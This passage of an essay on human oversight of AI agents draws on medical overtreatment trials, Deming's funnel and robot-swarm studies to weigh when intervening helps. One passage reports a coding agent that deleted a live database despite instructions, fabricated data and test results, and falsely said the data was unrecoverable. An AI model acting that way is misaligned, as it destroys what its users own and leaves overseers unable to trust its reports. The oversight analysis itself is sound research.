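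Singh (2021), in *Heuristics in the delivery room*, analysed records of about 86,000 births and found that after a patient had complications during a vaginal delivery, obstetricians were more likely to deliver their next patient's baby by caesarean. They were also more likely to choose a vaginal delivery for the next patient after complications during a caesarean. The previous patient's complications had nothing to do with the next patient's needs, and the switches had small negative effects on patients' health.

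A bad outcome therefore seems to push experts away from whatever they did last. If overseers react the same way, an agent's failure will make them intervene more, but an intervention that visibly ruins a good run could make them intervene too little. Overseers will see agents fail far more often than they see interventions ruin good runs, because someone who stops a run usually doesn't find out that it would have succeeded.

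People may also judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to tie their pay to either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

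Experience may not teach overseers when to trust an agent. An overseer who watches an agent closely will see more of its errors and may start to override it, even if it is more reliable than she is.

### When reacting to a failure is rational

One objection is that a failure is evidence about the agent that failed. Suppose that one in ten of a company's agents is misconfigured and fails half of its tasks, while the rest fail 5% of theirs. An agent chosen at random then has a 9.5% chance of failing its first task. The overseer in the earlier example should leave it alone, because 9.5% is below that overseer's break-even failure rate of about 14%.

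If the agent fails that first task, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it is misconfigured rises from 10% to 53%, and the chance that it fails the next task rises to 29%. She should now intervene. Three successes in a row would bring the chance of failure down to 11%, and she should then stop intervening. But she can count those successes only if the agent achieves them unaided, so an overseer who takes over after a failure and stays in control won't get the evidence that would justify handing control back.

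Failures can also cluster because one causes the next. Agents work from a record of their past actions, and a mistaken claim in that record can become the premise of a later action. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give the example of a coding agent made by Replit, which deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had already fabricated data and test results, and it later wrongly reported that the database could not be recovered.

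Yan and colleagues model this with a *Hawkes process*, in which every incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + φ(t − s₁) + φ(t − s₂) + …

where μ is the baseline rate, s₁ and s₂ are the times of earlier incidents, and φ shrinks as an incident recedes into the past. An agent that has just made several mistakes is therefore riskier than one whose mistakes are old, even if their work is equally good at the moment.

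To see whether real agents behave like this, Yan and colleagues tested whether the history of incidents improved predictions of the next one. It did in both records of coding sessions and a benchmark of multi-step tasks, but the gain was modest. In the 78 coding sessions kept for testing, which contained 52 incidents, the improvement amounts to making each incident about 1.2 times as likely under the model. They call the analysis exploratory. It also cannot show that one mistake caused another, since mistakes may have clustered because some sessions were harder than others. The difference matters to an overseer because the added risk should fade as the agent moves on if one mistake causes another, but persist if the task is hard.

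They then simulated a project and trained a controller to decide when a human should take over from the agent, how carefully to check the work and when to hand control back. After a burst of incidents, the controller favored a takeover more strongly. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and shifted toward returning the work to the agent. It scored better than leaving either the agent or the human permanently in charge, and better than a similar controller that used the number of past incidents but not their timing.

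How much human control was worthwhile depended heavily on how contagious the incidents were. When the agent began in charge, the human was in control 46% of the time at the standard setting. That share fell to 0.9% when each incident's effect on later ones was halved, and rose to 74% when the effect was 1.5 times as large. The fixed cost of human control mattered almost as much. Raising it from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the human's share from 76% to 14%.

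This is a good argument for temporary vigilance after an incident, but the model optimistically assumes that human overseers notice incidents at once and that checking makes further incidents less likely. It includes a penalty for taking over, but taking over never ruins a run that was about to succeed, which was the main harm from intervening in the experiments with critics. Adding that harm to the model would presumably make the best controller slower to take over.

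Clustering also does not justify most of the human reactions described above. A complication in one patient's delivery does not make the next patient's delivery more dangerous. If physicians had reason to learn from bleeds in patients on warfarin, they had reason to learn from strokes in patients not taking it. The participants who rejected an algorithm after watching it outperform a person had already seen the comparison that mattered. An overseer has a better reason to react when the next decision is part of the same run, because the agent may still be relying on its earlier mistake. The reason is weaker for a new run on an unrelated task, and weaker still for a different agent that resembles one whose failure made the news.

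The evidence considered here does not show whether overseers make these distinctions. Yan and colleagues simulated a controller rather than observing people, and none of the other studies of AI agents discussed so far measured how overseers behaved before and after a salient incident. The warfarin study suggests a way to measure this. A company could compare how often developers interrupted other agents, on unrelated tasks, in the weeks before and after they saw an agent fail badly. If they interrupted more often afterward, but those agents failed no more often than before, the incident would have changed the developers' behavior without changing the risk.

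## Clinical overtreatment set off by monitoring

A hospital patient on a monitor is in much the same position as an AI agent whose overseer checks constantly. The more often staff look, the more abnormal readings they see, and someone usually acts on them. Medicine offers better evidence than the stock market about the consequences, because researchers have randomised the readings, the monitoring and the treatment, and counted how many patients recovered or died.

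*Overtreatment* is medical treatment whose expected harm to the patient exceeds its expected benefit. It can follow *overdiagnosis*, which *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* defines as the diagnosis of an abnormality that would never have caused symptoms, illness or death. Treating such an abnormality cannot improve the patient's prognosis, so it can only do harm. *Evidence of potential overdiagnosis and overtreatment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, the plan for a review of research on children, notes that overtreatment can also occur without overdiagnosis. For example, a doctor may correctly diagnose a baby with a chest infection and slightly low oxygen, but giving the baby extra oxygen may still do more harm than good.

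Monitoring leads to overtreatment because staff treat the deviations from normal that instruments detect, and the treatment itself does some harm. The harm outweighs the benefit if most patients would have recovered without treatment (a low baseline failure rate in the break-even formula), or if treatment rescues few of the patients who would not have recovered.

### When staff treat the number

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger or toe to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. In the 1980s and 1990s, hospitals began to use oximeters routinely on infants with bronchiolitis, a common viral lung infection. Over the same period, the rate of hospital admission for the illness more than doubled, according to MDedge's *Clinicians "bedeviled" by oximetry readings*. The timing alone does little to show that oximeters caused the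 increase, since much else in medicine changed over those two decades.

Schuh and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of oximetry on hospitalization in bronchiolitis*, falsified some oximeter readings to test whether the readings affected hospital care. They recruited 213 infants with mild to moderate bronchiolitis at an emergency department in Toronto. They randomly assigned each infant's oximeter to show either the true saturation or a figure three percentage points higher, and the doctors did not know which they were seeing. Within 72 hours, 41% of the infants with true readings had been hospitalized or received more than six hours of active hospital care, compared with 25% of those with inflated readings.

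The infants with inflated readings did not do noticeably worse. About 14% of them made an unscheduled medical visit, compared with 21% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. According to NEJM Journal Watch, no child needed intensive care, and the difference in hospital care disappeared once the analysis accounted for the displayed number. That is what one would expect if the doctors were responding to the number. However, the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. A complication that affects one infant in 50 would have about a 12% chance of not appearing among 105 infants.

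In 2006, a British guideline set a target oxygen saturation of at least 94% for infants with bronchiolitis, while an American one set it at 90%. Neither target had been tested in a randomised trial. *Oxygen saturation targets in infants with bronchiolitis (BIDS)* (Cunningham, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) compared them in 615 infants admitted to eight British hospitals. The researchers told staff to give oxygen whenever the display fell below 94%. Half of the oximeters showed a true saturation of 90% as 94%, so staff unknowingly applied the lower target to infants on those oximeters. The infants were only mildly or moderately ill, and the trial did not establish how low a baby's oxygen could safely go.

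Staff gave oxygen to 73% of the infants on standard oximeters and 56% of those on altered ones. Coughs took a median of 15 days to clear up in both groups, and the uncertainty around the difference stayed within the two-day limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the thresholds equivalent. Parents in the altered group judged their infants back to normal about a day sooner. Twelve of these infants were readmitted to hospital within 28 days, compared with 23 in the standard group. The altered group had more stays in a high-dependency unit (13 against 8), but adverse events overall did not differ significantly.

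The infants on altered oximeters were also fit to go home after a median of 30 hours, compared with 44 hours for the others. Some of that gap follows from the design, because a baby counted as fit only after feeding well and spending four hours at a displayed saturation of 94% or more, which the altered oximeters showed sooner. The 14-hour difference therefore largely measures how long the displayed reading kept babies in hospital. The evidence that they could safely leave comes from the data on coughs and readmissions.

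A lower threshold could be expected to reduce oxygen use and lead to earlier discharge. But the infants also fed well sooner, got back to normal sooner and returned to hospital less often, which Cunningham and colleagues did not expect and can only speculate about. Oxygen dries a baby's nose and the tube partly blocks it, which makes feeding harder because infants breathe mainly through the nose. A longer hospital stay also gives a baby more time to catch another infection there. But staff may simply have encouraged feeding more when the display looked normal. The researchers did not test the children's later mental development, although they argue that such mild and brief shortages of oxygen pose little risk to it.

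Guidelines have since moved towards a lower saturation threshold for giving oxygen and less monitoring. The *Australasian Bronchiolitis Guideline* (2025) recommends oxygen for most infants of six weeks or older only when saturation stays below 90%, and advises against routine continuous oximetry for stable infants. *Assessment of Continuous Pulse Oximetry Monitoring in Infants With Bronchiolitis* says that dips in saturation do not necessarily reflect how ill a baby is, and that relying on the monitor may mean fewer hands-on examinations and more alarm fatigue.

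The same experiment had a very different result in babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy. *NeOProM*, the plan for combining five such trials, describes oximeters that displayed saturation three points too high or too low, so that staff unknowingly aimed for either 85–89% or 91–95%. *Strategies for the prevention of bronchopulmonary dysplasia* reports that fewer babies in the lower range still needed oxygen at 36 weeks, but their risk of death was 17% higher (confidence interval 4% to 31%) and more of them developed a serious bowel disease. A researcher who had measured only how much oxygen the babies received would have counted the lower range as a success.

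### Correcting the signal and harming the patient

Most of the dips in the bronchiolitis trials were probably harmless, but correcting a deviation can make the patient worse off even when the deviation is a real sign of danger. Oxygen saturation and heart rhythm are *proxy signals*, measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as survival. Treatment can improve the signal without improving the outcome.

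After a heart attack, damaged muscle often produces extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper, explains why suppressing them seemed sensible. The extra beats prevent the heart from filling properly and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill within minutes. Doctors could also see that several drugs suppressed the extra beats well.

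The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether these drugs saved lives. The researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs, so the treatment was working by that measure before the comparison started. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs should have prevented, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A second phase tested another drug, and the researchers stopped it early too because more of the treated patients were dying, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

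An individual doctor would have found this very hard to notice. Among 20 such patients, she could expect one or two deaths in ten months if they took the drugs and perhaps one if they didn't. Every heart tracing would have indicated that the treatment was working, and when a patient died of an abnormal rhythm, she could reasonably have blamed the heart attack.

Extra beats could still be a good warning sign despite this result, because a signal can predict who will die without showing whether a given treatment will save them. Similarly, an agent's risk of failure does not show how much intervening would help. The trial also does not show that the drugs harm everyone, since its patients had all had a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the result too broadly, withholding flecainide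 from people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Watching a birth continuously

Staff watched both groups equally closely in the oximeter trials, but trials of fetal monitoring varied how closely staff watched. During labour, staff can follow a baby's condition by listening to the heartbeat at intervals or by using cardiotocography, in which a machine records the heartbeat and the mother's contractions, often continuously. An abnormal recording may mean that the baby is short of oxygen, in which case a quick delivery could prevent brain damage or death.

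Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* combines 13 trials involving more than 37,000 women. Women with continuous monitoring had 63% more caesareans and 15% more births with instruments such as forceps than women whose midwives or doctors listened to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. Babies in the continuously monitored group had half as many seizures. Rates of death and cerebral palsy did not clearly differ between the groups, but both outcomes are rare and the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for deaths runs from 41% fewer to 23% more.

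The extra caesareans are hard to dismiss as pure overtreatment because continuous monitoring also reduced seizures in newborns. Seizures occurred in about one birth in 500. If 5% of women would have had a caesarean with intermittent listening, continuous monitoring of 1,000 labours would lead to about 32 more caesareans and prevent about one seizure. A caesarean carries risks for the mother, which the trials did not assess. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on whether the seizures lead to lasting harm. Cochrane considers that unsettled and suggests following up the babies from the trials, who are now adults.

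Most of the trials took place before 1994, and only two were of high quality. Cochrane rates the evidence on caesareans as low-quality and the evidence on seizures as moderate. Caesareans have become much more common since those trials, so the same percentage increase could now mean far more additional operations.

The limits of fetal heart rate recordings help explain the extra operations. According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, a normal recording is very good evidence that the baby has enough oxygen, but most abnormal patterns are poor evidence of a lack of oxygen. Continuous monitoring presumably shows staff more of these patterns, and each one is a reason to consider operating.

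It is less clear whether the extra caesareans come from checking more often or from using a machine that records the baby's heartbeat. Most of the trials changed both, because staff in the comparison group listened to the heartbeat at intervals without recording it. One trial of 4,044 women used the machine in both groups and varied only whether it ran continuously or at intervals. Women monitored continuously had 29% more caesareans, but the confidence interval runs from 16% fewer to 97% more. The printed record may therefore lead to caesareans regardless of how often staff record the heartbeat.

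Some hospitals make a short recording of the baby's heart rate when a woman arrives in labour, before there is any sign of trouble, and even this can lead to further monitoring. Another Cochrane review found that women who had this initial recording were 30% more likely to have continuous monitoring later and 28% more likely to have staff take a sample of the baby's blood. A more recent review, *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies*, found no significant difference in how many babies needed intensive care or were in poor condition five minutes after birth. Doctors call this kind of sequence a cascade. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but nobody decides at the start whether the whole sequence is worthwhile.

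### Testing a threshold on patients

Blood transfusion is a useful case because doctors give red blood cells when a patient's haemoglobin falls below an explicit threshold. The extra cells carry oxygen to the organs, but a transfusion can weaken the immune system, obstruct small blood vessels and put more fluid into the circulation than the heart can handle. Researchers have no theory that predicts where the benefit starts to exceed the harm, so they have randomly assigned patients to different thresholds.

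*A Multicenter, Randomized, Controlled Clinical Trial of Transfusion Requirements in Critical Care* (Hébert, Wells and colleagues, 1999), known as TRICC, compared two transfusion thresholds in 838 patients in Canadian intensive care units. Doctors transfused one group when haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre and the other only when it fell below 7. The lower-threshold group received less than half as much blood, and a third of its patients received none. Within 30 days, 18.7% of the lower-threshold group had died, compared with 23.3% of the higher-threshold group.

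That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But the 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about ten percentage points fewer deaths with the lower threshold to one point more, so restraint is unlikely to have done much harm on average. The trial ended early for lack of recruits and could not establish that restraint was better. Younger and less severely ill patients benefited most. Among those under 55, 5.7% died with the lower threshold and 13.0% with the higher one. Patients with heart disease had similar death rates either way, and Hébert and colleagues named heart attacks and unstable angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart) as possible exceptions.

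Later trials in other groups, with more than 21,000 patients in all, supported the lower threshold, which halved blood use with no difference in deaths or complications. The MINT trial, led by Carson and Brooks (2023), then tested the possible exception in 3,504 people with anaemia who had just had a heart attack.

| | Critically ill patients (Hébert and colleagues) | Heart-attack patients (Carson and Brooks) |
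|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 7 g/dl | 7 or 8 g/dl |
| Higher threshold | 10 g/dl | 10 g/dl |
| Units of blood per patient, lower threshold | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Units of blood per patient, higher threshold | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Deaths within 30 days, lower threshold | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Deaths within 30 days, higher threshold | 23.3% | 8.3% |

In MINT, 16.9% of patients with the lower threshold died or had another heart attack within 30 days, compared with 14.5% of those with the higher one. This difference also just misses statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Carson and Brooks conclude only that they cannot rule out harm from restraint. Neither trial settles much by itself, but patients with the lower threshold were 20% less likely to die in the first trial and 19% more likely to die in the second. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large would occur about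 2% of the time if the threshold had the same effect in both groups. The trials were two decades apart and used slightly different rules, but the most likely explanation is that a heart already short of oxygen tolerates anaemia less well.

The right threshold may vary even among heart-attack patients. When a blocked artery had caused the attack, the risk of death or another attack was 32% higher with the lower threshold. When the heart had simply needed more oxygen than it was getting, the risk was only 5% higher. Carson and Brooks did not adjust these subgroup results for multiple comparisons, so they are only suggestive. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) similarly warn in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment* that a treatment's positive average effect can conceal many low-risk people who gain nothing. If an overseer applies one threshold to every agent and task, a good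 average result will likewise not reveal where that threshold is wrong.

### Why doctors lean towards treating

Foy and Filippone (2013) argue in *The case for intervention bias in the practice of medicine* that doctors generally tend to intervene, whether with tests, drugs or surgery, when leaving the patient alone would be reasonable. They call this *intervention bias*. In *Screening and overdiagnosis*, Bulliard and Chiolero (2015) list several reasons why doctors overdiagnose and therefore overtreat: they fear missing a diagnosis or being sued, they may earn more by doing more, and their patients want reassurance. Companies have an interest too. The philosophical paper on sponsorship bias discusses an argument that drug industry money distorted the evidence for suppressing extra heartbeats.

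Doctors are blamed more readily for failing to treat than for treating unnecessarily, partly because the two mistakes leave different evidence. Suppose that 100 patients have the same slightly abnormal reading, and that treatment would save two of them from serious harm but cause equally serious harm to three others. Treating everyone is then worse than treating no one. But if a doctor treats nobody, she will have two injured patients whose records contain a warning she ignored. If she treats everybody, three patients will have complications from a treatment that the reading seemed to justify. Nobody can tell which of the 100 would have been fine without it because, as Bulliard and Chiolero point out, overdiagnosis is rarely identifiable in an individual patient.

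Nelson, Sartwelle and Rouse blame continuous fetal monitoring and the lawsuits connected with it for high rates of caesarean birth, which they put at a third of births in the United States and a quarter in England. They object that monitoring persists despite evidence that it does not reduce cerebral palsy. The recording is permanent, so a lawyer can point years later to the moment when someone should supposedly have operated, but there is no equivalent record to show that a caesarean was unnecessary.

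*Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* observes that people often accept overtreatment in order to catch every case, because they place such a high value on the chance of a successful treatment. This can be a sound judgement when the disease is deadly and the treatment mild, but it becomes a bias when people count the missed cases and leave out the physical, emotional and financial harm of needless treatment.

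Blame can also lead doctors to treat less. The Ontario doctors prescribed less warfarin after a patient had a serious bleed, a harm they could trace to their own decision to prescribe it. Doctors may be avoiding whichever harm other people can trace to them, and when a monitor has recorded a warning, that is usually the harm from failing to act.

### From patients to agents

Overseers of AI agents also rely on proxy signals. In the database migration, the developer uses the failing tests to judge whether the program will eventually work. If she insists that the agent get them passing immediately, it may restore parts of the old library. The tests will pass, but the migration will be further from completion. As in CAST, the signal that prompted a correction may improve even if the outcome doesn't, so she should judge the correction by whether the task succeeds.

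A cascade can also begin with one needless intervention, as it did when the critic interrupted Qwen-3-8B even though it already had the right answer. Fetal monitoring suggests that extra checking can also start a cascade if each ambiguous result leads to another test. An overseer can limit this by deciding before a check what she would do with each likely result. If none would change her decision, she has little reason to run the check.

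Unequal blame probably affects AI oversight too, though the clinical evidence can't establish that. An engineer who allows an agent to delete a customer's data will have to explain why she ignored the warning on her screen. If she stops 50 runs in a month that were going fine, she causes scattered delays that nobody attributes to her. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are responding to the warning or to the work could borrow the method of the oximeter trials. It could randomly raise or lower the displayed risk score on test tasks where mistakes do no damage, then measure how much the number of interventions changes with the score.

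The main weakness of the comparison with medicine is that many agent tasks can restart from a saved copy, as in the branching experiments described earlier. Doctors cannot return a patient to her condition before an operation to see how she would have done without it, so they learn a treatment's effect only as an average across hundreds or thousands of people. Even 838 patients left the best transfusion threshold uncertain. A company could take the agent runs that its reviewers stopped, let several copies of each continue in isolation, and count how many succeeded. It could then identify particular interventions as likely mistakes, and managers could hold reviewers to account for needless stops as well as missed failures.

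Both kinds of error are also easier to correct when an agent's actions can be undone. An overseer who waits too long can restore an earlier version of the files, and one who stops a good run can restart it, although in the experiments with rollbacks, undoing even a single step derailed some agents. Neither remedy works once an agent has sent a payment or published a customer's records. Those actions, like surgery, are hard to reverse, so an overseer deciding whether to allow one has to rely, as a doctor does, on what happened in similar cases.

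## Overcorrection when a system is noisy or slow to respond

In the medical trials, a needless treatment harmed the patient who received it but did not affect the next patient. Overseers, however, often adjust the same process repeatedly, so each correction affects later results. If those results vary by chance, an overseer who corrects every error will make them vary more. If the process also responds slowly, her corrections can make it swing back and forth. Both are cases of *overcorrection*, a response that is larger, earlier or more frequent than the underlying deviation warrants and therefore adds error.

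### Deming's funnel

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the problem with a funnel, a marble and a target marked on a table. An operator repeatedly drops the marble through the funnel and notes where it stops. Even if the funnel is directly above the target, the marble rolls a little way off at random. The operator can leave the funnel alone or try to improve her aim after every drop. For example, if the marble stops two centimetres to the right of the target, she can move the funnel two centimetres to the left.

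The table shows five drops along a single line, measured in centimetres, with positive numbers to the right of the target. The marble rolls by the same random amounts whether or not she moves the funnel.

| Drop | Miss if the funnel stays still | Funnel position if she corrects every miss | Miss if she corrects every miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
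| 4 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The squared misses add up to 16 if she leaves the funnel alone and 29 if she moves it. After the third drop, she moves the funnel four centimetres to the right, although it was only one centimetre too far left. The other three centimetres correct for a random roll that will not happen again.

To find the long-run effect, let x_t be the funnel's distance from the target at drop t, and let e_t be the random roll, which has an average of zero and a variance of σ². The miss is y_t = x_t + e_t. If the operator corrects a fraction g of each miss, the funnel's next position is

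x_{t+1} = x_t − g·y_t = (1 − g)·x_t − g·e_t

Each roll is independent of the ones before it, so the variance V of the funnel's position settles at the value that satisfies V = (1 − g)²·V + g²σ². Solving this gives V = gσ²/(2 − g). The miss also includes the new roll, which adds σ²:

variance of the misses = σ² + gσ²/(2 − g) = 2σ²/(2 − g)

If she never moves the funnel, g is 0 and the variance is σ². Correcting a tenth of each miss raises the variance by about 5%, and correcting half raises it by a third. Correcting the full miss doubles it, because each miss is then the new roll minus the previous one, and the variances of two independent rolls add. If she moves the funnel by more than the miss, the variance rises further, and once g reaches 2 it grows without limit.

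### Correcting on old news

Suppose the operator learns where a marble stopped only after the next one has fallen. To isolate the effect of the delay, ignore the random rolls and start with the funnel six centimetres too far to the right. The first two marbles both miss by 6, because she drops the second before she hears about the first. She then moves the funnel six centimetres to the left, and the third marble hits the target. But the next report is about the second marble, which fell before she moved the funnel. It shows a miss of 6, so she moves the funnel another six centimetres to the left. If she keeps correcting in full, the misses are

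6, 6, 0, −6, −6, 0, 6, 6, …

and the pattern repeats every six drops. Without the delay, her first correction would have fixed the aim for good.

With the delay, the funnel follows the rule x_{t+1} = x_t − g·x_{t−1}. When g is between a quarter and 1, the funnel swings back and forth, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √g at each drop. Correcting half of each reported miss gives 6, 6, 3, 0, −1.5, −1.5, −0.75, 0, so the swings soon die out. With full correction, the factor is 1 and the swings never shrink. If she corrects a quarter or less, the funnel approaches the target without overshooting.

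Random rolls make the delay more costly. The variance of the misses becomes

2σ² / ((1 − g)(2 + g))

When half of each error is corrected, the variance is 1.6σ² if reports arrive late, compared with 1.33σ² if they arrive on time. With late reports, the variance grows without limit as g, the fraction corrected, approaches 1, because every random roll starts a swing that hardly fades.

The operator could still correct the first miss in full if she then ignored the report on the second marble, since that marble fell from the old position. The misses would be 6, 6, 0, 0. She could also take the miss reported for each marble and subtract any moves she had made since that marble fell. Either method works only if she knows how long the delay is.

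### When some correction is right

In Deming's experiment, the funnel starts on target and only the operator moves it. If it instead starts a distance b from the target and she never corrects it, the average squared miss is σ² + b², where σ² is the variance of a single roll. Correcting every miss in full makes it 2σ², which is better than doing nothing when b is larger than σ. She can do better still by correcting less as results accumulate, starting with all of the first miss, then half of the second, a third of the third, and so on. After n corrections, the funnel's distance from the target depends only on the average of n random rolls, which has a variance of σ²/n.

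If the process drifts, she should never stop correcting. Suppose that someone nudges the funnel between drops by a random amount with variance τ². The nudges add up, so without correction the funnel wanders further and further from the target. With corrections and no delay, the variance of the misses is

(2gσ² + τ²) / (g(2 − g))

and the best fraction satisfies g² = (τ²/σ²)·(1 − g). It depends only on the size of the drift relative to the noise. In the table, τ/σ compares the typical nudge with the typical roll, and the variances are multiples of σ².

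| Drift relative to noise (τ/σ) | Best fraction to correct | Variance with the best fraction | Variance with full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 62% | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 91% | 10.91 | 11.00 |

Full correction works poorly when drift is small, but never correcting eventually works worse. If drift is a tenth as large as the noise, then for about the first hundred drops, an operator who never moves a well-aimed funnel gets smaller misses than one who fully corrects for each miss. After that, the operator who never moves it gets larger misses. When drift is three times as large as the noise, full correction is almost ideal.

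An operator can't tell from a single miss whether drift or noise caused it. Several misses on the same side are better evidence of drift, but the operator has to wait to see them. Some operators use a dead band, a range of small errors they don't correct.

### Replanning for unmanned vehicles

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often people should revise the plans of machines they supervise. Participants supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched for hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Planning software proposed new schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or edit. Accepting a new schedule was also an intervention, because it changed the vehicles' tasks.

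The software prompted operators to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Faster prompting raised their workload and lowered the performance of both the operators and the vehicles. About 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative also added to their workload and reduced what the vehicles could achieve.

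*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, appears to analyse the same experiment, but its results make the size of the effect less clear. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the prompts. Those nine searched less of the area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds. Their results at 45 and 120 seconds were statistically indistinguishable, and an overall test that also included a comparison operator found no significant effect of the interval.

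The nine were busy for an average of 44% of the session, well below the 70% at which performance tends to fall in this kind of work, so overload probably doesn't explain their poorer searching at the fastest rate. The comparison operator accepted every proposed plan, usually within half a second, and never added a task, yet the vehicles still searched more of the area as the interval between plans grew. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because the vehicles searched only when they had no other task. A new plan could assign them to track or attack a target, so less frequent plans left them more time to search. Replanning can therefore affect results by changing what the vehicles do, even if it takes almost none of the supervisor's attention.

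The same comparison shows that human intervention was valuable. The nine operators changed about 30% of the plans and found up to 50% more targets than the operator who accepted everything. They made no measurable difference to how many hostile targets the vehicles destroyed, a task that followed fixed rules. The researchers chose these nine for analysis partly because they had outperformed the other 22, so the 50% probably overstates what a typical person would add.

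One remedy is to let people choose how often the software prompts them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2012), Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 operators a dial that set the interval between prompts from one second to six minutes, or turned the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third.

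Operators used the dial in 62% of sessions, but the starting interval still influenced their choices. The median of the sessions' average intervals was 30 seconds for sessions that started at 30, 45 seconds for those that started at 45, and 93 seconds for those that started at 120. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when they started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets when they started at 45 than when they started at 30 or 120. The starting interval made no significant difference to the area searched.

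More frequent replanning doesn't seem to explain these results. The starting interval had no significant effect on how often operators opened the planning screen on average, or on how busy they were. The average interval they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance either. After a fast start, nearly all operators replanned rapidly, whereas after a slow start some replanned rapidly and others infrequently. The prompts may also have distracted people from identifying targets, but the experiment did not test that. The results show that a bad default can do harm even when people are free to change it, but the mechanism is still unclear.

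The best replanning rate also depends on the goal. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), another report on adjustable prompts, found that more replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well. Waiting longer is not always better for the operator either. People in the earlier experiment generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before replanning, and Clare and colleagues suggest they may have been bored.

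### Waiting for a swarm to settle

A group of robots that coordinate among themselves may need time to adjust to a command. *Neglect benevolence* means that such a group performs better when the operator waits between commands. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with *neglect tolerance*, the length of time that an operator can ignore a robot before performance suffers.

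Walker and colleagues simulated a swarm of 40 robots that an operator steered by giving them all a direction. Each robot read the direction with a random error, then repeatedly adjusted its course towards the average of its neighbours' courses. Robots that stayed in contact eventually moved the same way. Each new command introduced new errors, so the robots had to align their courses again. The operator could also tell them to keep a suitable distance from one another. This held the swarm together, but doing it too early or too often made the swarm stray further from the intended direction.

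Twenty-one people used the swarm to search for 40 targets, and a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once. In one condition, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was ten seconds old, so people waited 20 seconds to see a command's effect.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with a predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction commands per session | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
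| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay led people to give fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. But people also found fewer targets, and finding targets was the purpose of the task. The experiment varied the delay rather than the number of commands, so it can't show how many targets people would have found if they had given fewer commands with an up-to-date picture.

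The more useful result came from the predictive display, which showed where each robot would be by the time the operator could see the effect of a new command. People still gave few commands, and the swarm stayed well connected, but they found almost as many targets as they did without a delay. The display did part of the calculation that Deming's operator needs when her reports arrive late. Without such help, people may not wait long enough. With the delay, operators often told the robots to adjust their spacing before the effect of the last change of direction was visible.

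*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides clearer, mathematical evidence that waiting can help. It defines the idea formally, proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment to act. In a linear system, the rate of change is proportional to the distances, so something twice as far from its goal moves twice as fast.

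A one-dimensional example shows why waiting can save time. Suppose a robot is at position 0 and heading for position 10, and the distance to its goal halves every ten seconds. The operator now wants it at position 5. If she gives the new command immediately, the robot slows down as it approaches and takes about 56 seconds to come within 0.1 of the new goal. If she waits ten seconds, the old command will have carried the robot to position 5, and she can then give the new command to keep it there.

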